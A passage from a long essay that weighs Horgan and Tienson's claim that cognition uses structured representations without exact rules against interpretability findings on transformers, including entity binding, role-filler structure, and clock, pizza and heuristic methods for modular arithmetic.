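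The philosopher John Heil similarly objected that a finite task could take longer than the history of the universe, and he doubted that calling it "doable in principle" would help anyone who wanted to model human thought. Aizawa replies that his argument adds no units or running time to the network, so any limits that Horgan and Tienson impose on it will still hold when he has stated its rules. But Heil's worry is about the rules, and a full list of them can go far beyond those limits even when the network stays within them.

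Aizawa also considers networks whose activations vary continuously. A table for such a network would be infinite, and a computer might be unable to calculate the relation between inputs and outputs exactly. He says there could still be an exact law, such as an equation that gives the animal's confidence that it should flee as a function of its confidence that a dog is present. Horgan told Aizawa that he did not want to rely on such representations. That was probably wise, since an exact equation about confidence is the kind of law that Horgan and Tienson reject in van Gelder's models.

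### A mapping, a set of weights and a rule about thoughts

The difference in size between a network and its table is much larger for a modern language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads 1,000 at a time, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with one row for each input could never exist. But a model with 100 billion weights fits on an ordinary hard disk.

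Someone who says that such a model "follows exact rules" could mean any of three things:

- **An exact mapping exists.** Each input leads to a definite output, or to a definite set of probabilities for the next token. This is true of any network whose units obey exact rules, and it would be true even if nobody could write the mapping down.
- **The weights compute the mapping compactly.** The network produces the right row of the table when it needs it, without storing the rest. This is true of any model that people can actually run.
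- **A compact rule exists in terms of what the network represents.** Someone could state, in a manageable number of general instructions about dogs, leads and fences, how the network gets from one thought to the next.

Aizawa's argument establishes the first claim, and the second is an engineering fact. Horgan and Tienson disagree with classicism about the third, which doesn't follow from the other two.

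Some networks, such as the small sonar network, have such a rule, and researchers have recovered exact algorithms from some small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But not every network is guaranteed to have one. A network might take 20 considerations about whether to flee as inputs and pass them through 1,000 hidden units to a single output. It would have 21,000 weights, far fewer than the million or so rows of its table. But if hidden unit 437 responds to a mix of growls, fences and the time of day, an instruction about that unit isn't about any of those things.

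The line between the second and third claims is not perfectly sharp. A mathematician could write the whole network as one formula with only the 20 considerations as variables and the hidden units as intermediate steps. In a sense this formula is a rule about growls and fences. But it contains 21,000 unexplained numbers and no general statement that a person could apply to a new case without doing the whole calculation. For the same reason, one can doubt that the weights of a network trained on moral cases are a moral code.

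Horgan and Tienson's requirement that rules be "general" and "interrelated" is probably best understood as a matter of degree. A rule is more like a program the more cases it covers for its length, and the more of its steps can be interpreted in terms of what the system represents. The dog network's two rules meet both criteria well. The enormous formula meets only the first well, and a table for a language model meets the first badly. On this reading, Aizawa is right that Horgan and Tienson never defined a notion of tractability that excludes his tables, but they had a real distinction in mind.

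### Does a digital simulation settle the matter?

Suppose engineers used a digital computer to run a network that thought as people do. Their program could take in a thought, convert it into an activation pattern, multiply and add the right numbers, and convert the result back into a thought. This looks like the program Horgan and Tienson said could not exist.

Horgan and Tienson had already rejected this implication in 1993. A programmable, representation-level rule must refer only to features of representations that play a representational role, and they held that a system could conform to programmable rules at a lower level without conforming to any programmable rules at the level of representations. The engineers' program contains instructions about units and weights but need not contain any about thoughts, just as a program that simulates weather needs no rule about storms.

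In *Modelling the noncomputational mind*, Horgan (1997) makes a stronger claim in reply to a critic, Litch. He argues that transitions between cognitive states can fail to be tractably computable even if a discrete-state system produces them and the transitions between that system's own states are tractably computable. This sounds paradoxical, because the system evidently does compute what comes next.

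Multiple realization offers one way to make sense of this. To run, the program needs a particular activation pattern that realizes the starting thought. If different realizations lead to different next thoughts, a single run shows only one of them, while the cognitive transition function covers them all. Suppose that 300 on-off units could vary freely without changing the thought. There would be 2³⁰⁰ realizations, or about 2 × 10^90, and without a shortcut, a computer would have to try them all to find every possible next thought. It could easily work out one thinker's next thought from the exact state of her units, but not all the next thoughts possible for people who share her current thoughts.

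This defence works only if different realizations of the same thought sometimes lead to different next thoughts. If they always lead to the same one, the engineers' program computes the cognitive transition function, using only the weights and a scheme for translating between thoughts and patterns. In 1993 Horgan and Tienson wrote that classicism separately assumes that human cognitive transitions conform to a tractably computable function, and complained that classicists had never given independent grounds for this assumption. The simulation would then be good evidence for it. Horgan and Tienson could keep only the narrower claim that no program made of rules about what the thinker represents computes the function.

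Horgan does concede one point to Litch. He distinguishes two ways in which thinking might conform to programmable rules whose operations on representational structure are all primitive. He grants that classicism is not committed to the first, but maintains that it is committed to the second. He had to draw this distinction a year after the book came out, which suggests that the phrase "representation-level rule" was less clear than the 1993 definition makes it seem.

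### Structure without rules

The philosopher James Garson rejected Horgan and Tienson's combination in "No Representations without Rules" (1994), which examined the prospects for a compromise between the classical and connectionist paradigms. Horgan and Tienson replied in "Representations Don't Need Rules" (1994), published in the same volume of *Mind & Language*.

There is a natural reason to think the two go together. The role-swapping matrix shows that a thought's parts can have effects, but it is also an exact rule. Without such a rule, a sceptic may doubt that the network has the structure and treat talk of parts as just a convenient way to describe it. Garson later raised a similar doubt, comparing syntactic structure with the equations of physics, which describe the planets without guiding them.

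Horgan and Tienson's 1993 paper answers part of this question well by separating two assumptions that, they say, people often treat as one. The first is that thinking is sensitive to the structure of representations, and the second is that it conforms to exceptionless rules about them. The second implies the first, but not vice versa. For example, an experienced editor pays attention to the subject of every sentence she revises, and would revise many sentences differently if their subject and object were swapped, but that doesn't mean she has an exact rule for revising them.

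Aizawa returned to the syntactic argument after Horgan and Tienson had answered it in their 1996 book and another paper. He held that their answers still did not meet his version of the challenge. He also described another kind of cognitive architecture that might be called computational but has neither classicism's rules and representations nor Horgan and Tienson's representations without rules. If such an architecture is possible, proving that a network computes is not enough to show that it thinks by rules.

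## Do transformers have structured representations?

The syntactic argument is about networks whose activation patterns are structured thoughts. Horgan and Tienson knew of no such network in 1988, but language models are now the obvious candidates. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read and change every number inside it, so they can test the first tenet experimentally.

### How a transformer works

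Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" from the vector at one position and a "key" from the vector at that position and at each earlier one, and scores how well the query matches each key. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. It then combines information from those positions in these proportions and brings it to the query's position. The rest of the layer is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token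 in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The model's weights are the same for every text, but the vectors, which are its activations, depend on the text.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A structured representation has parts that can recur in other representations, and something that binds each part to a role, such as subject or object. To represent that Ann loves Bo, for example, a model needs patterns for Ann, Bo and love, and something that marks Ann as the subject and Bo as the object. The binding must also affect what the model does next, because otherwise the structure wouldn't explain any of its behaviour.

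The last requirement is the hardest to check. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, you can estimate how many passengers a taxi has carried from the wear on its back seat, but the wear has no effect on where the taxi goes next.

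Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing it and observing the effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked to name a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

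The lens had found "Spanish" in the activations in every task, so a probe would have given the same result for all of them. Only the exchange showed that the model used this representation to choose an author but not to continue the text.

### Who lives where

In an early study of binding, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. They proposed that it does this by adding matching tags, which are themselves vectors, to its vectors for a person and a country that belong together.

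They tested this on the language model LLaMA-30b. Over 500 samples, they averaged the difference between the activations for the second country in a text and those for the first. Averaging cancels out what is specific to France or Thailand and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should therefore swap the tags without changing the countries. If the proposal is right, the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

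| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap the countries' tags, using random vectors of the same size | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two cities, so an accuracy near zero means the model nearly always chose the other person's city. The fourth row is the most convincing. An intervention can change a model's answers simply by damaging the model, but damaging it again would not restore the right answers.

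The tags are also reusable. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three people and three countries with tags from other tasks. Tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags, 31% for random vectors and 33% for guessing. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

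However, they found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that nine models, tested on ten binding tasks, relied partly on an item's position in the text. Position worked well near the beginning and end but became unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms gave sharper signals. So there is good evidence that language models bind things together, but less reason to expect a single format for all bindings.

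A shared tag also records only that two items belong together, not which role each one plays. That is enough for Alice and France, because a country can't live in a person. But if Ann and Bo share a tag, the tag alone doesn't determine who loves whom.

### Roles and fillers

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for roles directly. One of them is Smolensky, and they asked whether ordinary networks, which nobody designed to use his tensor products, end up using them anyway. They gave each word *i* a filler vector *fᵢ* and each position a role vector *rᵢ*, and fitted an equation to the network's own representation of the whole input:

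representation ≈ *W*(*f₁* ⊗ *r₁* + *f₂* ⊗ *r₂* + …) + *b*

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's coordinates. They then replaced the network's representation with the one computed from the equation and let the network continue its computation. Its behaviour changed little or not at all. They found such structure in seven large language models and studied one of them, GPT-OSS, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

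They also changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The words were the same before and after, so only their arrangement can explain the change in behavior.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object". A network like that could have one thought without being able to have its rearrangement, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said we don't find minds of that kind in people. McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the two vectors had been unrelated, the first set of sentences could not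 have been used to predict the second.

Subject and object are roles that occur throughout a model's training text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied roles that exist only within a single prompt. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens, followed by an unfinished third. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "glove tin glove", the model should complete "moss bell" with "moss". It got 95% of such problems right, although the tokens have no useful associations with one another.

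"Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the last word has a different role in each, since it repeats the first word in one and the second in the other. The researchers took activations at that word from the second kind of text and put them into the first. If the activations represent only the word, this should make no difference. If they represent its role, the model should now continue "moss bell" with "bell" rather than "moss". Replacing the activations of certain attention heads in the early layers had this effect. As the researchers switched off the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the least involved heads in the same layers, as a control, they had to switch off almost all the heads to lower the probability as much.

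The roles were not perfectly abstract, because activations for words in the same role were similar but also kept traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing, and suggest that this might explain why both language models and people reason better about some subjects than others. Horgan and Tienson need not see these traces as a flaw, as a classicist would, because their first tenet is that the laws of cognition are sensitive to content as well as structure.

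### Does the structure extend to new cases?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for structure was systematicity, which is a fact about what thinkers can do. Someone who understands "twice" and learns what "hop" means can immediately understand "hop twice". In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a standard neural network that they had optimized for this kind of skill. People and networks had to learn instructions from a few examples and then follow new combinations of them. Of the seven models they considered, some symbolic ones were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and some neural ones were flexible but unsystematic. Only the specially trained network was as systematic and flexible as people. Devitt reported in New York University's announcement that it also did better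 than ChatGPT and GPT-4.

That was an advance on the networks of the 1980s, but it answers only part of the challenge. Fodor and McLaughlin complained that a designer could wire a network to be systematic or not, and Lake and Baroni deliberately trained theirs to be systematic. Their result shows that a neural network can be systematic, but it doesn't settle whether networks trained for other purposes usually are.

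Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, tested ordinary language models on a related task. Each prompt gave one example of a rearrangement and some new material to rearrange in the same way. In their illustration, "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the model has to do the same with a sentence about a dog that chased a cat. The actual test used random two-letter strings instead of real words, so knowing English didn't help. GPT-4 did best, with 75% of 100 prompts right, compared with 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Later models are much stronger, so these scores from September and October 2024 are a poor guide to what transformers can do now.

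The same paper has a more lasting result about small transformers trained from scratch on the task. Three of them learned from about 280,000 prompts and got between 86% and nearly 100% right on new prompts of the same kind. But all three scored below 1% when asked to rearrange strings they had seen only in simple copying exercises. Despite their high scores on familiar strings, they had learned to rearrange particular strings rather than whatever filled a role.

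What a network learns depends partly on how varied its training is. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on patterns like those in Yang's study. When the vocabulary was small and the rules were few, the networks first solved the task by simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. A network can therefore give right answers before it has symbolic structure. Large language models learn from far more varied text, which may be why researchers find structure in them that small networks often lack.

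A transformer can also have such structure in principle. Smolensky and colleagues built a slightly modified one by hand that completes the rearrangements by processing symbols, and they can say what every connection in it does. But they acknowledge that the way it marks which tokens belong together is challenging to extend to recursive structures, such as a thought about another thought.

### Thoughts and standing knowledge

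Horgan and Tienson also distinguish passing thoughts from morphological content, which in a network is the distinction between activations and weights. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar-looking division inside language models. They compare it to global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

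Their first evidence for a workspace is that the model uses the same representation to answer different questions. The researchers took prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in the same way in each. The model answered every question as if it were about China. They repeated this with months, animals and number words, for 192 trials in all. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. A language of thought requires parts like this, which many later processes can use, but a success rate of about half is weak support for the idea that every concept works this way.

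About 25 word directions are typically active in the workspace at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Yet the workspace has most of the influence on what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each concept into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts.

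The model does other tasks without using the workspace. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts a new line at about the right column, but the lens shows no numbers. When it is asked how long a line is, the lens does show numbers, and changing them changes the answer. In one case, this intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

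The line-breaking case shows that the model has active information outside the workspace, so we shouldn't treat the workspace as the model's thoughts and everything else as morphological content. The length of the current line depends on the text the model has just read, whereas the weights were fixed beforehand. So the length must be somewhere in the activations, even though the lens doesn't find it. Gurnee and colleagues are therefore distinguishing active information that the model can report and use flexibly from active information that it can't, rather than from information in the weights.

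Another of their experiments comes closer to what Horgan and Tienson had in mind. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent a spider. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly. This suggests that the model represents the animal first and then computes the number of legs, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "ant" direction already contains some of the number 6.

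The fact that ants have six legs isn't in the prompt, and the researchers put in only the ant, so the number of legs came from the weights. This is much like Priya going to the chair on Tom's right without first thinking about his hearing. The experiment doesn't prove that the model used the fact without representing it, because the model may represent it briefly between one layer and the next, and the researchers didn't look for that. Feng and Steinhardt's task also needs information from both the activations and the weights. The model gets from the text that Alice lives in France's capital, so this has to be in the activations, but it learned in training that the capital is Paris.

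### How far the first tenet holds

The edits are strong evidence that the structure is in the network and not just in the researchers' equation. A good fit alone would not show this, because McCoy and colleagues chose the roles before fitting the equation, a flexible enough equation can fit almost anything, and the same grid of numbers can be the sum of quite different sets of parts. But if "clever" were bound to its role only in the equation, moving it would not make the network behave as if it had been given the other sentence. The tests on new combinations and the random-vector controls make it even less likely that the method created the structure.

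Another doubt is harder to dismiss, because most of this evidence comes from short prompts that spell out the relations in question, such as who lives where or who helped whom. A model that keeps track of a sentence it has just read may still be unable to form a structured thought of its own. The spider experiment shows that models use concepts that appear nowhere in the text, but "spider" is a single concept. The lens can't supply the missing evidence, because it produces a list of words ranked by strength. A list containing "Ann", "Bo" and "envy" wouldn't show who envied whom.

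On present evidence, large language models meet the structural part of the first tenet for simple relations stated in a text. They bind reusable parts to roles, and changing the bindings changes the output to match the new structure. Horgan and Tienson could not say this of any network in 1988. The bindings are approximate, and a model may use several mechanisms for them. The tenet also requires the representations to have meaning, but the experiments show only that they carry information about the text and guide the answers correctly. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text, but explain that they use the word only for convenience.

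There is less evidence of structure in thoughts that the model works out for itself. Researchers could test for it by giving the model a story that implies, without saying, that Ann envies Bo, and then swapping the two roles inside the model. If the model then predicted that Bo would spoil Ann's party, rather than that Ann would spoil Bo's, that would be good evidence of a structured thought that the model had inferred rather than read.

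## Do transformers process representations by rules or by soft tendencies?

Horgan and Tienson deny in their second tenet that exact, programmable rules take a thinker from one representation to the next, and in their third they hold that soft laws do so instead. Structured representations are compatible with either view. To find out which is true of a transformer, researchers have to work out how it processes its representations, and they have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic.

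### A rule that nobody programmed

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%.

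Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network finds an answer:

1. It turns each number into an angle, as if moving the hand of a clock. Each unit moves the hand by the same fraction of a turn, such as 14/113, so 100 puts the hand at about 140° and 50 puts it at about 70°. The network stores an angle as two numbers, its sine and its cosine.
2. It adds the angles, which here gives about 210°. Since it has only sines and cosines to work with, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

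   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

3. It compares the result with the angle of every possible answer from 0 to 112. The score of an answer is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 if the two angles coincide and less if they don't. The angle for 37 is also about 210°, so 37 scores 1.

One hand is not enough. At this speed the angle for 45 is only 3° from the angle for 37, so 45 scores almost 1 as well. The network therefore uses five hands that move at different speeds and adds up the scores. If the five count equally, the right answer and two wrong ones compare like this:

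| Fraction of a turn per unit | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 35/113 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| 41/113 | 1 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 42/113 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 52/113 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | −1.97 |

The statement "the answer is the sum modulo 113" would describe any network that got the sums right, whatever its method. To show that this network really uses the five hands, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the five frequencies from the output scores in turn, and each removal made the error much larger. The five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the output scores. The rest seems to be noise, since removing it cut the network's error by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines of the summed angles, and without these the network did worse than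 guessing.

This is a representation-level rule, about numbers and the angles that stand for them. It covers 12,769 cases in three steps. A programmer could write it in a few lines, but it came entirely from training.

For roughly the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorized answers, and removing the five frequencies hardly hurt its performance on the sums it had seen. It then built up the clock method gradually and, between about 9,400 and 14,000 rounds, discarded the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to a penalty on large weights that they included in the training, because the clock method needs smaller weights than memorization. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never generalized. So a network can begin with something like Aizawa's table and end with a compact rule, if its training favors economical solutions.

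After this result, we can't expect soft laws in language models just because they are trained networks rather than hand-written programs. The result does little to undermine Horgan and Tienson's view of thinking in general, because the network represents only numbers. It has no equivalent of Maria's diet, and nothing it represents could lead it to depart from the rule.

### Same sums, different methods

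Networks that do the same task perfectly can follow different rules. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. One method, called the clock, requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, such as cos x and cos y, and attention makes this possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, the network learned another method.

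The network still places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two it has to add. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 4 + 9 all come to 1, and the midpoints of these three pairs lie on a single line through the centre of the dial. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to finding which slice of a pizza the midpoint is in.

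The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. On a clock dial, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three it got 91.4% right, and with all six it got every sum right.

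The clock network and the pizza network give the same answer to every sum, so you can't tell them apart from a table of inputs and answers. You can see the difference only by looking inside the networks or damaging them. This supports the earlier point against Aizawa that a correct table may leave out what governs a network.

Most of the networks in this study did not recognizably use either method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks add to future work.

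The others may still have a rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that apparently different solutions to this task share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Modular multiplication is an even better example of how a rule can be missed. Earlier researchers looked for waves in networks trained on it and found a jumble of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the jumble appeared because they had analysed the numbers in the order that suits addition. Only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are put in the order that suits multiplication.

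The right order comes from the powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The networks had turned multiplication into addition, and then used the clock. Researchers had missed this compact rule because they described the activations in the wrong terms. So failing to find a rule in a language model is only weak evidence that it has none.

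### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other skills. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from another prompt to see which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, they found about 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers.

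Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only the score of 158.

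Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they consider neither an algorithm nor memorization. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't.

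Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They report that the models represent a number as a point on a "helix", which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 in the same place, so it tracks the last digit.

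To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one, calculated from the nine terms of the helix formula. At best, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activations and 3.1 for activations calculated from a polynomial with as many terms. They then traced the calculation through the model and found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

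Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" that language models add by the clock method. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which a representation-level rule would have to describe, and they only suppose that it uses trigonometric identities. So they have good evidence about the calculation's inputs and outputs, but less about how the model gets from one to the other. They also allow that the clock may be one method among several, particularly in the Llama model, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

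The two studies may be describing the same neurons at different levels of detail. For example, a neuron's input might rise and fall with the sum, repeating every 10 and peaking when the sum ends in 8. Its activation function cuts off the low values, so the neuron is active mainly for sums that end in 8 or a nearby digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that this neuron reads the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues would say that it implements a heuristic about the last digit.

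Later work has found more neurons that fit both accounts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds, including a neuron for results whose units digit is 6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, which match features that other researchers had reported in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the heuristics in three Llama models stay largely the same whether a problem is written in symbols, words or computer code, though less so for division. This result suggests that the heuristics respond to the numbers the model represents, not just to particular characters in the text.

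A bag of heuristics resembles a set of soft laws, because each heuristic favours some answers and can be outweighed by others. But the model combines the heuristics by adding their contributions and favouring the answer with the highest total. A few thousand conditions about numbers, each with a fixed strength, and an instruction to add the strengths would make a clumsy but valid program.

The heuristics are less exact than their labels. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the sums that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the heuristic covers. A neuron labelled "first number even" may therefore fail to respond to 226. They also compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more heuristic neurons associated with them, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes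 therefore seem to come from a weak signal rather than a competing consideration. They also don't show what transformers are capable of, since newer models do advanced mathematics.

These studies could hardly have found soft laws, because they used sums with little or no surrounding text and, for most of their experiments, only sums that the model got right. In ordinary text, what should follow "10 + 3" depends on the context. The answer is 1 if the numbers are hours on a clock, and in the programming language Python it is 103 if they are strings of characters. If a story says that a boy always adds one too many, the likeliest continuation may be 14. A model that handles all these cases has exceptions to the generalization that it completes "a + b" with the sum, and the exceptions come from other things it represents. Horgan and Tienson ask whether an exact rule covers such exceptions, and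 experiments on bare sums can't answer that.

### Tracing the steps in a larger model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a much wider range of tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a "replacement model" in which 30 million features, many with a recognizable meaning, replace the neurons, because single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features affect which others, then tested it by changing the features in the original model. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, sets out the method.

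In their simplest example, the model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This looks like a rule that takes any state to its capital, but the rule is not the only cause of the answer, because "shortcut" reasoning coexists with the two steps. When the researchers swapped in a place that wasn't a US state, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. A purely formal rule, "name the capital of X", would treat every X alike, but this step seems to depend on what kind of place X is. This dependence fits Horgan and Tienson's claim that the laws of cognition are sensitive to content, but it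 doesn't show that the law is soft, because a programmer could write an exact rule that treats states and countries differently.

Another example comes closer to competing cognitive forces. The model was writing a couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it", and it finished the second line with "rabbit". Before it began that line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and changing them changed the ending. The model has to combine two considerations, because the last word must rhyme and also make sense after a first line about a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Perhaps their method missed plans in the others, or the model doesn't always plan. If it doesn't, it matters for Horgan and Tienson's view whether anything else the model represents explains when it does.

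Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves much unexplained. Their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The replacement model doesn't exactly reproduce the original, so they add "error nodes" to make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

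Each graph also applies to a single prompt, so even a complete graph would explain only one train of thought, much as a full account of why Maria stayed in her chair last Tuesday would explain only what she did that evening. To find a general law, we would need many such cases and a way to tell what they have in common.

The studies report their successes in very different units:

| Study | Models | Method that the models seem to use | What the researchers measured |
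|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | Clock | Five waves explain 95% of the variation in the output scores |
| Zhong and colleagues | One-layer transformer with fixed attention, addition modulo 59 | Pizza | The formula explains about 99% of the variation when the network has one circle |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Four language models, four operations | Bag of heuristics | 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B fit a type of heuristic |
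| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Three language models, addition up to 99 + 99 | Clock on a helix | Fitted waves for GPT-J's top neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real values |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, many tasks | Several, depending on the task | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 91% is the share of neurons that got a label, not the share of answers that the labels predict. Nikankin and colleagues also report that the components they identified account for 96% of the model's performance, meaning only that the model does nearly as well when the other components are held at their average values. That result shows where the calculation happens, but it would be true whatever method those components used. The 95% and 99% figures come closest to measuring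 how much behaviour a stated rule explains, but they come from tiny networks that do only one task.

### A formula for every transformer

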